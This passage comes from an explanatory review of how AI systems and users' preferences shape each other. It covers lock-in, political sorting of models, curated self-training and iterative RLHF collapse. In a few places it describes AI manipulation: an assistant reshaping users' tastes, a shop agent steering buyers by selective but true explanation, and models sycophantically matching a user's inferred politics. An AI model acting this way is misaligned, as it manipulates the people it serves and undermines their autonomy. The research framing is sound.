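These can lead to opposite conclusions. In the guitar example, learners with their original taste open 50 folk lessons in every 100, or 30 blues lessons. Once they have a taste for blues, they open 90 blues lessons in every 100 and, let's say, 40 folk lessons. Suppose also that 20% of them would have come to love blues without the assistant. Treating openings as a rough measure of liking gives these results:

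| Standard | Value of a folk lesson | Value of a blues lesson | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial taste | 50 | 30 | Folk |
| Taste without the assistant | 48 | 42 | Folk |
| Taste afterwards | 40 | 90 | Blues |

Using initial preferences can cause lock-in, even though it seems the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a client who starts out approving of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because the chatbot will have helped keep his views the same.

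This standard also doesn't reliably prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. If a company infers initial preferences from clicks, it may also end up protecting people's quickest reactions. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* recommends surveys and structured questions to find out what people value on reflection.

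The second standard, the preferences someone would have had without the system, allows for ordinary change, but nobody can observe those preferences for an individual. If 30% of the learners would have come to love blues on their own, instead of 20%, a blues lesson would be worth 48 and a folk lesson 47, so blues would become the better choice. Random recommendations are only a rough substitute for having no recommender. A system also gets no credit under this standard for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

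Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of an influence draws on what they have learned from experience, but any influence that makes them glad of it will pass this test. The ratings of Claude suggest this is a real problem, since the people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs were still satisfied. Later regret therefore seems to be better evidence against an influence than later approval is for it.

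Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule that doesn't require choosing between these standards. Under it, a system should act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would rule out turning someone into a conspiracy theorist, even if they would later be grateful for it. But when the possible preferences conflict, doing nothing is often the only option the rule allows.

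Comparing preferences before and after may not settle the question. The same paper shows that, with a different story, the numbers in its conspiracy example can also describe a change that many people would welcome. Whether an influence is legitimate then depends partly on how it works, such as whether it relies on good evidence or on deception.

### The case against freezing preferences

Removing a system's incentive to change preferences is different from giving it an incentive to keep them fixed. Krueger and colleagues make this distinction because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. A guitar assistant that was penalized whenever a learner's taste changed would have a reason to hide blues from the people most likely to love it. Such a penalty would make teaching and therapy nearly impossible, since people often use them to change.

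Freezing preferences also assumes that people already have them. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that AI agents should help non-experts construct preferences as well as ask about them. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots may not know that tread depth affects which ground is safe to walk on, so asking what depth they want is pointless until someone explains why it matters.

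The researchers divide a product's features by what a buyer needs to form a preference. A question is enough for some features, such as price, but others require examples or an explanation. To test this, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after hearing an explanation.

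Saracay and colleagues then built a simulated shopping test in which five AI models advised buyers with incomplete preferences. Each model could talk to the buyer for up to five turns before recommending five items, and the buyer chose one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led buyers to the right item 27.6% of the time, and 94.3% when it received the full list of preferences at the start. No model exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books, though newer models may do better. The models could usually find suitable items but often taught buyers too little to recognise the right one.

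This is a good reason not to treat a person's first request as the preference to protect, but it is weaker evidence that agents can help people form preferences they would endorse. The sweater study showed that people could answer after an explanation, but not whether they still agreed with their answer later. In the shopping test, each simulated buyer had a target item from the start and preferences never changed once formed, so the agent was helping buyers discover preferences that the researchers had already set.

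When a buyer's target is fixed, an agent loses points for steering the buyer towards something else. Real shoppers have no fixed target, so a shop's assistant trained to increase sales would gain from teaching them to want the boots the shop most needs to sell. It could do this without saying anything false. If those boots were narrow, for example, it could explain tread depth accurately and never mention width.

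## One shared model or separate models for separate audiences

Suppose 60 of 100 guitar learners prefer folk and 40 prefer blues. If they all use one assistant, trained on everyone's behaviour, it will tend to suggest folk, and some blues players may drift towards folk. If the folk players mostly use one assistant and the blues players another, each assistant will learn to suggest more of what its users already play. The same feedback loop can make people more alike or push groups apart, depending on whose behaviour trains which model. The main studies concern factual beliefs and politics rather than hobbies.

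### How a shared model can lock in an error

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a group of people who consult the same language model. Everyone is trying to estimate one unknown number, such as how many hours it takes to learn a song. In each round:

1. Every user makes a new observation, which is right on average but contains a random error. The language model makes one too.
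2. The language model combines its own observations with what the users currently believe.
3. Each user combines their own observations with the language model's latest estimate.

More confident beliefs count for more. If a user's own observations average m with confidence p, and the language model's estimate is v with confidence q, the user's new belief is

(p × m + λ₂q × v) / (p + λ₂q)

with a confidence of p + λ₂q. Here λ₂ is the user's trust in the language model. A user with a λ₂ of 0 ignores it, and a user with a λ₂ of 1 takes its confidence at face value. The language model combines beliefs in the same way, and λ₁ is the trust it places in each user.

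With full trust, this is the correct way to combine independent evidence. But the language model's estimate already includes what the user believed earlier, and the user's belief already includes the model's earlier estimates. Each update treats the other side's view as new evidence, so the same observations are counted repeatedly.

Qiu and colleagues consider a group of N participants, made up of one language model and N − 1 users. They prove that everyone eventually reaches the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1. If the product is greater than 1, the group locks in a false belief.

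With 100 users and one language model, N is 101 and the group locks in when 100λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. Both kinds of trust need only be just above 0.1 for this to happen, so the group can lock in an error even when the users and the model discount each other's confidence by almost 90%. The table shows what happens when every user gains one unit of confidence from a new observation.

| Trust on each side | The language model gains | Each user gets back | Each user gets back after three round trips |
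|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 12 | 1.44 | 2.99 |

The echo of each observation dies away at 0.08 but keeps growing at 0.12, while new observations arrive only at a steady rate. After enough rounds at 0.12, new evidence hardly changes the group's estimate, and the group becomes ever more certain of a result that depends mostly on its earliest observations.

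A "false" belief in this theorem is one that isn't exactly right, and the theorem doesn't specify the size of the error. If 100 people make independent errors, most of the errors cancel, so the group could lock in an estimate very close to the truth. The theorem assumes independent errors, so it doesn't cover an error that many users share from the start, which would be more dangerous because averaging doesn't remove it.

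The threshold also seems easier to pass as the number of users grows. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 on each side would be enough, though Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the language model instead gives each of its 100 users a weight of 1/100, so that it averages their confidence rather than adding it up, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so users would have to trust the language model's evidence more than their own. Whether a real assistant is at risk therefore depends on whether it becomes more certain of something because more people repeat it. The paper doesn't estimate either kind of trust for a real system.

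### Looking for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 AI agents play people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, an "authority" formed a view from the group's opinions and passed it to the agents, who then revised their own. The researchers scored opinions from 0 to 1, with opposing positions at either end. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In one run, the average moved from close to 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

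The instructions made agreement likely. The researchers told the agents that the authority was an expert, required them to take a clear stance and gave them no new evidence. The same small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both the authority and all 100 agents, so its own leanings may have affected the view the group settled on. The simulation illustrates how people could converge if they behaved like these agents, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way.

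For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Jin and colleagues also used. They extracted the concepts that came up in about 838,000 conversations over a year, after removing likely automated use for most analyses, and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped into broader clusters. The diversity of a set of concepts is

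1 − log(average of T / T_uv) / log T

where T is the size of the whole tree and T_uv is the size of the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a cluster of 1,000, diversity would be 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. It is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across concepts on all subjects, diversity fell in both groups.

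They then tested whether diversity turned downward when the site switched to a new version of a model, which OpenAI might have trained on more recent human data. It did at all three switches they could test, although one result depended on how they measured diversity. They also compared the most active 1% of users with themselves over time. Diversity was lower with new versions on all six measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

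The drops fit the lock-in hypothesis, but several other things could have caused them. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to another. The mix of users may have changed, since people who found the chatbot unhelpful probably left. A new version might also change what people discuss for reasons unrelated to their feedback, for example by refusing more questions about religion. The increases may have occurred because people discovered more uses for the chatbot. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the drops occurred, or whether OpenAI trained on these conversations.

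The concepts people mention don't necessarily show what they believe. Someone who asks 20 questions about one religion may be losing faith in it. The WildChat analysis therefore gives some evidence that conversations became narrower around new releases, but little evidence that users came to agree with one another, let alone that they locked in false beliefs.

### How separate audiences can pull models apart

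Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, study the possibility that people with different politics choose different models, each model learns from its own users, and the resulting differences influence who chooses each model next.

There is fairly good evidence that people sort themselves in this way. In a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, the assistant built into X, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. *@Grok Is This True?* examines nearly 1.7 million fact-check requests that users sent to two AI accounts on X, Grok and Perplexity, in 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. When both accounts checked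 the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time and flatly contradicted each other 13.6% of the time.

To test whether audiences can change a model, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback about 500 political survey questions. The simulated users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans for one copy, and the reverse for the other. Each user preferred whichever available answer was most popular in their party. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ most.

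| Model | New questions on which the copies differed | With gentler training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |

The percentages in the middle column are averages over five runs. They include some differences due to chance, which the researchers did not measure by training two copies on the same audience. The political direction is more convincing, because in all five runs of every model, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, a given model would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing this in all five runs.

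The copies of Qwen also disagreed on nearly 40% of questions about whole subjects that the researchers had left out of training, and on average they differed in the expected direction. The effect carried over to new subjects less reliably in the other two models.

These figures don't estimate how far real assistants have moved apart, because few real audiences are split 90 to 10 and the simulated users were more uniform than real ones. If 60% of Democrats chose one answer and 40% another, every simulated Democrat preferred the first. The large difference between the two training methods also suggests that developers have considerable control over the result.

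### When small differences grow

No single round of training can show whether models keep moving apart, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated repeated rounds. Each user has a fixed political position between −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Half of the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4. Users tend to choose models close to their own position, and a number α sets how much closeness matters. A model at position z then moves to

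z + η(f − z) − rz

where f is the average feedback from its current users, η is how strongly it responds to them, and r is a pull back towards the centre. In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and r is 0.01.

A simplified version, with two models and every user at −0.4 or 0.4, shows when a small difference between the models grows. The table tracks the right-leaning model when the two start at −0.05 and 0.05.

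| | α = 4 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its users who lean right | 60% | 55% |
| Average feedback | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Its next position | 0.051 | 0.049 |

When α is 4, the model's users are further right than the model, so it moves right and attracts more users from that side. The two models settle at about −0.26 and 0.26, each with almost nine in ten of its users from one side. When α is 2, below the tipping point of 3 in this simplified version, the pull of the users is too weak and the models drift back together.

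The companion experiment is consistent with values of α from about 1 to 4, depending on how much people thought the models differed. Real users could therefore fall on either side of the tipping point. The main simulation, with 5,000 users and four models, set α at 4, near the top of that range. Small initial differences between the models grew, and a model that began slightly to the left of the others usually stayed there. The differences largely disappeared when the feedback was shuffled so that users still chose their models but each model learned from a random mix of users.

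In this simulation, users' politics are fixed and only the models change. It shows how people could end up with different sources of information, but not that their opinions would diverge as a result. Nobody has tested whether users would notice the differences that feedback creates between models and choose accordingly.

### When specialising helps

Two specialised assistants may well serve folk and blues players better than one shared assistant. *Competing AI* (2020) found in simulations that predictors competing for users came to specialise without being designed to. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) studied a market in which groups of users spend more time on services that predict them well, while each service retrains on its own users. They proved that any outcome that can recover from small disturbances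 assigns each group entirely to one service. Under mild assumptions, the arrangement with the lowest total prediction error is one of these outcomes. A single service might instead neglect a minority group until its members left, like the niche listeners on the music service described earlier.

*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models people who sometimes use a favourite service out of habit and otherwise pick the one that predicts them best. If habit decides at least half the time, a service can end up predicting its own users perfectly and everyone else arbitrarily badly, even when a single model would suit everybody. The service can't learn to serve the other people because it gets no data from them.

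As a remedy, the researchers propose that each service query its competitors' models and train on some of the answers. This helps if the competitors are good, and it closed the gap in experiments with film ratings, census data and product reviews. It also makes the services more alike, so it partly undoes the separation.

The standard for a service in these two papers is how well it predicts its users. That seems reasonable for guitar lessons, but in politics a model could meet the standard by repeating to each audience what that audience already believes.

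### Whether models in use have split

Tests of political assistants have had mixed results, and none isolates the effect of user feedback. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a Washington Post test of six models. Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, and Arya, from the conservative platform Gab, did so in 50%. Both leaned left more often than right. The Decoder suggests that Grok may have learned from the same data as other chatbots, or from their outputs. Shared training material could therefore keep models' political leanings similar even when companies market them to different audiences.

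A test of later models found a much larger gap. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, researchers asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. Grok chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT chose Democrats in 97%. The researchers used the developer versions because the consumer apps declined to answer the question. The models searched the web for different issues and relied on different sources, which may explain much of the gap. A company can also steer its model deliberately. A political difference between two assistants is therefore not enough to show that their users caused it.

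### What pooling feedback changes

Developers could prevent this kind of drift by training every model on feedback from all audiences. Törnberg and colleagues tested the idea by gradually replacing each copy's own audience with simulated users drawn from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | New questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
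| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a single run for each row. In another part of the study, the same setting without pooling gave 26.9% instead of 31.9%, so the size of each step is imprecise. The overall fall is much larger than that discrepancy, so it is good evidence that pooling reduced the differences in this model. Some differences remained even with full pooling, probably because each copy still received its own random sample of users.

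However, pooling recreates the shared loop that Qiu and colleagues worry about. Their formula can be applied to different ways of serving the same 100 users, with trust of 0.12 on each side.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 | 1.44 |
| Two models that each learn from their own 50 users | 50 × 0.12 × 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Two models that both learn from all 100 users | 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 | 1.44 |
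| A separate model for each user | 1 × 0.12 × 0.12 | 0.01 |

Splitting the users between two models brings the result below the lock-in threshold of 1, and pooling their feedback brings it back above 1. But splitting helps only if the weight a model gives each user doesn't depend on how many users it has. If a model with half as many users gave each of them twice the weight, the result would be 1.44 again. A personal model might give its only user's beliefs far more weight than 0.12. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation merely shrinks the echo chamber to one person.

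The two theories also describe different problems. The lock-in model has a correct answer that users' beliefs move towards or away from, while the sorting model has no correct answer and its users never change their minds. Pooling could help with a factual question on which each audience starts with its own misconception, because the errors could offset each other. On a matter of taste, pooling could favour the majority, as with the 60 folk players. Törnberg and colleagues point out that someone has to decide whose preferences the common pool represents. Competing companies also have little reason to share their feedback, so pooling may be easier within one company than between several.

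Lock-in comes from double counting, not from sharing a model in itself. If developers could subtract the model's influence from what users tell it, all 100 users could share the model without amplifying their early errors. But separating that influence from users' own views is as difficult here as it is with records of clicks.

### Differences inside one model

A single model can also serve different audiences by adapting to each user, as the shared reward models with personal weights do. This reduces the need for separate models but may give people with different politics different answers. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that stated each simulated user's party. Mistral then answered 19% to 24% of new questions differently depending on whether the user was a Democrat or a Republican, compared with 3% to 4% for Qwen. In the earlier test, which trained copies of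 each model on separate audiences, Qwen's copies had moved furthest apart and Mistral's least. That might suggest that models tend either to diverge when trained on separate audiences or to adapt to each user when shared, but the researchers trained each model only once in this experiment.

An assistant in everyday use shows a smaller effect. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 American ChatGPT users just before the 2026 midterms. Each user's account was used to ask the same political questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated the slant of the answers on a seven-point scale without being told which answers had used memory.

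With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. Answers were at least one point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least one point further away 14% of the time. The shift was not statistically significant for Republicans alone. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote, so the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

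Memory can produce this difference without retraining, because the assistant draws on the user's earlier conversations when answering. The audit did not test whether the slanted answers affected what users believed or asked next, so it can't show whether the difference reinforces itself.

Such differences are also easy to miss. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that the usual political questionnaires partly measure how a model adapts to the person it infers is asking. Two assistants could therefore look identical to an auditor using a new account even though their regular users receive different answers.

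## When generated content is retrained on users' choices

A recommender can promote only lessons that somebody has already made. Suppose instead that the guitar assistant composes practice pieces, offers each learner a few and trains its next version on the ones they pick. The picks now affect which pieces get made as well as how they are ranked. If learners pick more folk, the next version composes more folk and less blues, so people who would have picked blues are offered it less often.

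Image generators already produce data like this. Midjourney answers each request with four pictures, and the user can ask for a larger version of a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an example of curation, in which the generated outputs that users select become training data. The paper works out what happens if developers keep retraining on these selections while users' tastes stay fixed.

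### Curation with fixed tastes

In each round, the model generates K candidates and a user picks one. If r_k is how much users like candidate k, the chance that they pick it is

e^(τr_k) / (e^(τr_1) + … + e^(τr_K))

where τ is the sharpness of their choices. At τ = 0 they pick at random, and at high τ they nearly always pick the candidate they like best. The next model then imitates the picks. When K is very large, each item's share of the output becomes

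new share = old share × e^(τr) / (average of e^(τr) over the old output)

The average is the same for every item, so it cancels when two items are compared. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of one item against another by e^(τ × gap), where the gap is the difference between their values of r.

Suppose learners like folk pieces 0.1 more than blues pieces and τ is 5. Each round then multiplies the odds of folk by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

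| Round | Odds of folk against blues, many candidates | Share of folk, many candidates | Share of folk, two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 62% | 56% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 4.48 | 82% | 68% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 88% | 73% |
| 5 | 12.18 | 92% | 78% |

A learner who hears one piece of each kind picks folk only 62% of the time, yet folk makes up 92% of the pieces after five rounds and more than 99% after ten. Offering only two candidates slows this down, because both are often in the same style, and then the learner's pick makes no difference.

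Ferbach and colleagues proved that eventually only the best-liked items that the first model could produce remain. Curation therefore works much like reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to score well with a reward model while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. With many candidates, t rounds of curation have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every round. A company that simply trained on popular pictures from the web would be optimising, even without intending to, for the tastes of whoever made them popular.

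That is welcome if r measures whether a piece is in tune, but less so if it measures a slight leaning towards folk, because 38% of picks between the two styles still go to blues. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to users who differ from one another and choose inconsistently. With many candidates, only an average over all users matters, so a minority's favourite gets no share of the final output unless it ties for first place.

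Ferbach and colleagues also tested curation on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They generated 50,000 pictures per round and kept 2,500, using a classifier in place of users to choose them. When the selection favoured planes, the output collapsed to planes within ten rounds. Another run favoured pictures that the classifier identified confidently, whatever their class. The ten classes still became unequal in size, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Selecting for clear pictures can therefore make some subjects rarer even when nobody dislikes them.

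### When tastes follow the output

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' tastes change as well. They describe each item x by a list of features, φ(x), and the users' shared taste by a matching list of weights, w. The product of the two lists, w · φ(x), is how much users like the item. Each round has three steps:

1. Users pick among K candidates by the rule above, with r = w · φ(x).
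2. Developers retrain the model on a mixture of picks and reference data, which comes from outside the loop:

   p_next(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p(x) × H(x)

   Here p(x) is the item's share of the current output, p_ref(x) is its share of the reference data, and η is the synthetic share, meaning the part of the training data that consists of picks. H(x) is the factor by which picking raises or lowers the item's share.
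3. Tastes move towards the average features of the new output, φ̄, at a speed β:

   w_next = (1 − β) × w + β × φ̄(p_next)

The third step resembles the mere-exposure model of recommenders, in which a person's taste moves towards each item they are shown. In this step, though, taste moves towards the average of everything the model makes, including pieces that nobody picked.

This can change which item wins. Suppose the assistant starts by composing 20% folk and 80% blues, although learners like folk 0.1 more. The two styles share no features, τ is 5, there are many candidates, and the developers use no reference data.

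| Round | Share of folk, fixed tastes | Share of folk, drifting tastes (β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 53% | 11% |
| 4 | 65% | 2% |
| 5 | 75% | 0.1% |

With fixed tastes, folk eventually takes over, as the theory predicts. With drifting tastes, folk gains at first, but learners still hear mostly blues and come to prefer it by the end of the first round. If tastes drifted more slowly, with β at 0.01, folk would still win.

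Wei and colleagues proved that when η is 1, so that all training data are picks, retraining leaves the output unchanged only if users equally like everything the model still makes. A model that makes only one item meets this condition. If the assistant only ever composes one folk piece, learners have nothing else to pick, and their taste settles on that piece's features. The system therefore has a collapsed end state for each item the model can make, whereas with fixed tastes it could collapse only to a favourite.

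Wei and colleagues also proved that an item with a big enough lead will win, provided that no other item has the same features. The required lead is large. In the folk and blues example, the proof applies only once one style makes up more than 87.5% of the output and tastes are already close to that style. The proof does not show which style would win from an even start.

### How much reference data is enough

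Reference data can stop the collapse because it restores the content that users' picks leave out. In the table, tastes are fixed again, with folk 0.1 ahead, and the added reference data is half folk and half blues.

| Reference data as a share of training data | Share of folk in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 51% |

With drifting tastes, Wei and colleagues proved that the system has a single stable point, which it reaches from any start, if

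η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1

The constant L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) limits how much the picks can change when the model's output changes, and L_w = 2τe^(4τ) limits how much they can change when tastes do. The argument is similar to the earlier one for performative prediction, where retraining settles if behaviour responds weakly enough to the model. Here, more reference data weakens the response.

At τ = 5, L_p is about 970 million and L_w about 4.9 billion, so the condition requires η to be below roughly 10⁻¹⁰, or one pick in ten billion training examples.

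Wei and colleagues needed far less reference data in their experiments than the theory requires. In each of 20 rounds, an image model trained on CIFAR-10 generated 10,000 pictures, and a formula simulating users' choices, with τ set to 5, selected 5,000 of them. When the simulated users wanted airplanes and η was 1, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95%. When they wanted cats, cats came to dominate instead. With η at 0.1, a billion times the theoretical limit, all ten classes stayed close to equal whether the users wanted airplanes or cats.

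The theoretical limit is so low because the proof covers the worst case at every step. Even if users picked at random, the proof would require η below 1/6, although any amount of reference data would then be enough. For fixed tastes, Zhao and colleagues guarantee convergence under much milder conditions. The synthetic share has to be below 1/K, which is 25% when users choose among four pictures. With unlimited candidates, any positive amount of reference data is enough, as long as it includes some of the items users like most.

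However, the balanced runs are weaker evidence of safety than they look. At η = 0.1, 90% of the training data was real pictures, spread evenly over the ten classes. Each class therefore made up between 9% and 19% of the training data, whatever the users picked. Any model that imitated its training data reasonably well would have stayed fairly balanced.

At η = 0.5, the limits are 5% and 55%, and airplanes settled at around 50%. The equations then allow more than one stable point. Suppose the classes share no features, there are many candidates, and tastes have come to match an output of 50% airplanes. Picking raises the airplanes' share by a factor of 1.80, so the next training set contains

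0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% × 1.80 = 50%

airplanes, and nothing changes. The same calculation works for cats, so the starting point can still decide the outcome when half the data come from outside. At this sharpness, the real limit on η seems to be far above 10⁻¹⁰ but below 0.5.

The experiments also provide little evidence about drifting tastes, because β was only 0.01 in the main runs. After 20 rounds, the original taste still had 82% of its weight. Airplanes came to dominate because the simulated users preferred them from the start, a result that the theory of fixed tastes also predicts. In a run with β at 0.3, tastes first spread out towards the mixed output, which weakened the preference for airplanes. They then shifted back towards airplanes as these made up more of the output. The output still became concentrated, but more slowly.

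GPT-2, a text model, behaved similarly when Wei and colleagues trained it on news. When η was 1, sports stories made up more than 90% of its output within ten rounds. None of these runs involved real users, so the runs test whether imperfect models follow the equations but not whether people do.

### Choosing and paying for reference data

Because reference data establishes a minimum for each class, a company can use it to protect particular kinds of content. The company decides what to protect and what each reference example costs. Wei and colleagues' method then calculates the cheapest suitable mix for each of many values of η and chooses the cheapest overall.

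In the example, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8% of the output, although users wanted airplanes. Pictures of these protected classes cost 25 to 30 units each, while pictures of airplanes and automobiles cost 1. If a third of the training data is reference data, each protected class needs about 24% of the reference data, because 24% of a third is 8%. That leaves under 3% of the reference data, which the method filled with cheap pictures of automobiles.

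| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Smallest protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of all classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mix of all classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix met the target for a third less than the even mix that also met it. The saving would probably be smaller against a better-chosen even mix, since somewhat less than 80% reference data might have been enough. The designed mix also contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so it would not stop them from disappearing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a company could use the same method to filter out content it dislikes.

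The method worked less well for text. GPT-2 did not reproduce the proportions in its training data even when that data was all reference data, so the researchers compensated by giving the method a higher target. World news still ended at 14.0% of the output, just short of the intended 15%, and the designed mix involved a larger trade-off than the even one.

All this assumes that the reference data comes from outside the loop. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Even when they asked models to correct only the grammar of essays from 2021, the models changed the meaning. New text from human writers may therefore already carry the influence of earlier models. Older text avoids this problem, but it would keep pulling the model back towards the tastes of its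 time.

Reference data is also a limited defence against people who pick dishonestly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that mixing in real pictures moved the output back towards the real distribution, but that a limited number of them did not protect the model from malicious picks.

### Models that train on each other

Generated pictures and text circulate on the web, so one company's model may train on another's output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two such models, whose users have different fixed tastes, in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. If both models use enough real data, the pair still reaches a single stable point. In one simulation with simple statistical models, increasing the curated share of the first model's data improved results for its own users. It also helped the second model's users when the link between the models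 was weak, but made them worse off when the link was strong.

Zhang and colleagues also give a worked example in which curation backfires on the model that receives it. A text model and an image model respond to each other, and pushing the captions towards what users like lowers the users' score at the stable point. But with the numbers they chose, repeated retraining would overshoot that point by more each time and never reach it, so the example shows only that such a stable point can exist.

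### Collapse in repeated preference training

Companies that train assistants on people's comparisons of answers often repeat the process, using the latest model to write the next answers to compare. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study a failure of this loop that they call alignment collapse. The assistant produces more of the answers that the reward model overrates. Developers then retrain the reward model mainly on those answers, which can reinforce its mistakes instead of correcting them.

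The proposed remedy is to make the assistant account for its effect on the next reward model. An overrated answer scores well now, but its score should fall once people have judged it, so the method subtracts a penalty in advance. Nobody knows the true value of an answer, so a practical version estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed at its last update. If retraining has just lowered one answer's score relative to another's, the reward model was probably overrating the first answer.

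The researchers tested this on a small language model for 500 rounds, using another model in place of human judges. They compared answers to 817 questions that tend to lead models to repeat common falsehoods. Excluding ties, a version with access to the judge model's true preferences beat standard training 63% of the time, and the practical version beat it 55% of the time. Nearly half of the practical version's comparisons were ties. In smaller simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

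The remedy depends on judges whose preferences stay fixed, because their judgments help correct the reward model. If the judges' tastes followed the assistant's output, accounting for its future influence might instead encourage the assistant to change those tastes, like the assistant that gained by turning folk fans into blues fans.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while keeping the assistant close to an earlier model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that when developers repeat this, each round stays close to the model from the round before. If inconsistent judgments have pulled that model off course, the next round inherits the error and may add to it. The previous round's model is therefore a much weaker anchor than reference data, which stays the same as the model changes.

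Even one round of preference training can reduce variety. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites evidence that it narrows a model's outputs and can amplify the dominant preference. The remedies it reviews include recording a tie when people like two answers about equally, instead of labelling one as better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models differ in when they lose the most variety. For some, this happens while they are trained to imitate example answers, before anyone has compared their outputs, so users' choices can't explain all of the narrowing.

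### New items in old categories

A recommender needs a steady supply of new items to prevent runaway interest. A generator seems to provide this, since it can make every picture or practice piece different from the last.

But as with the conspiracy videos, new items don't help if a person's interest is in the whole category. In Wei and colleagues' airplane run, the model kept generating new pictures, but more than 95% of them were airplanes. Wei and colleagues also show mathematically why the output can collapse to one category while the pictures within it still vary. If two items have the same features, users' picks don't favour either one, so neither has to displace the other.

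Fiction has a similar pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) examines how language models reuse the same character names from one new story to the next. This repetition need not come from retraining on users' choices, but it shows that counting new items is a poor way to measure variety. Of the remedies the paper reviews, asking a model to list several possible answers with their probabilities restores some variety, but giving it a persona does not by itself make its vocabulary more varied.

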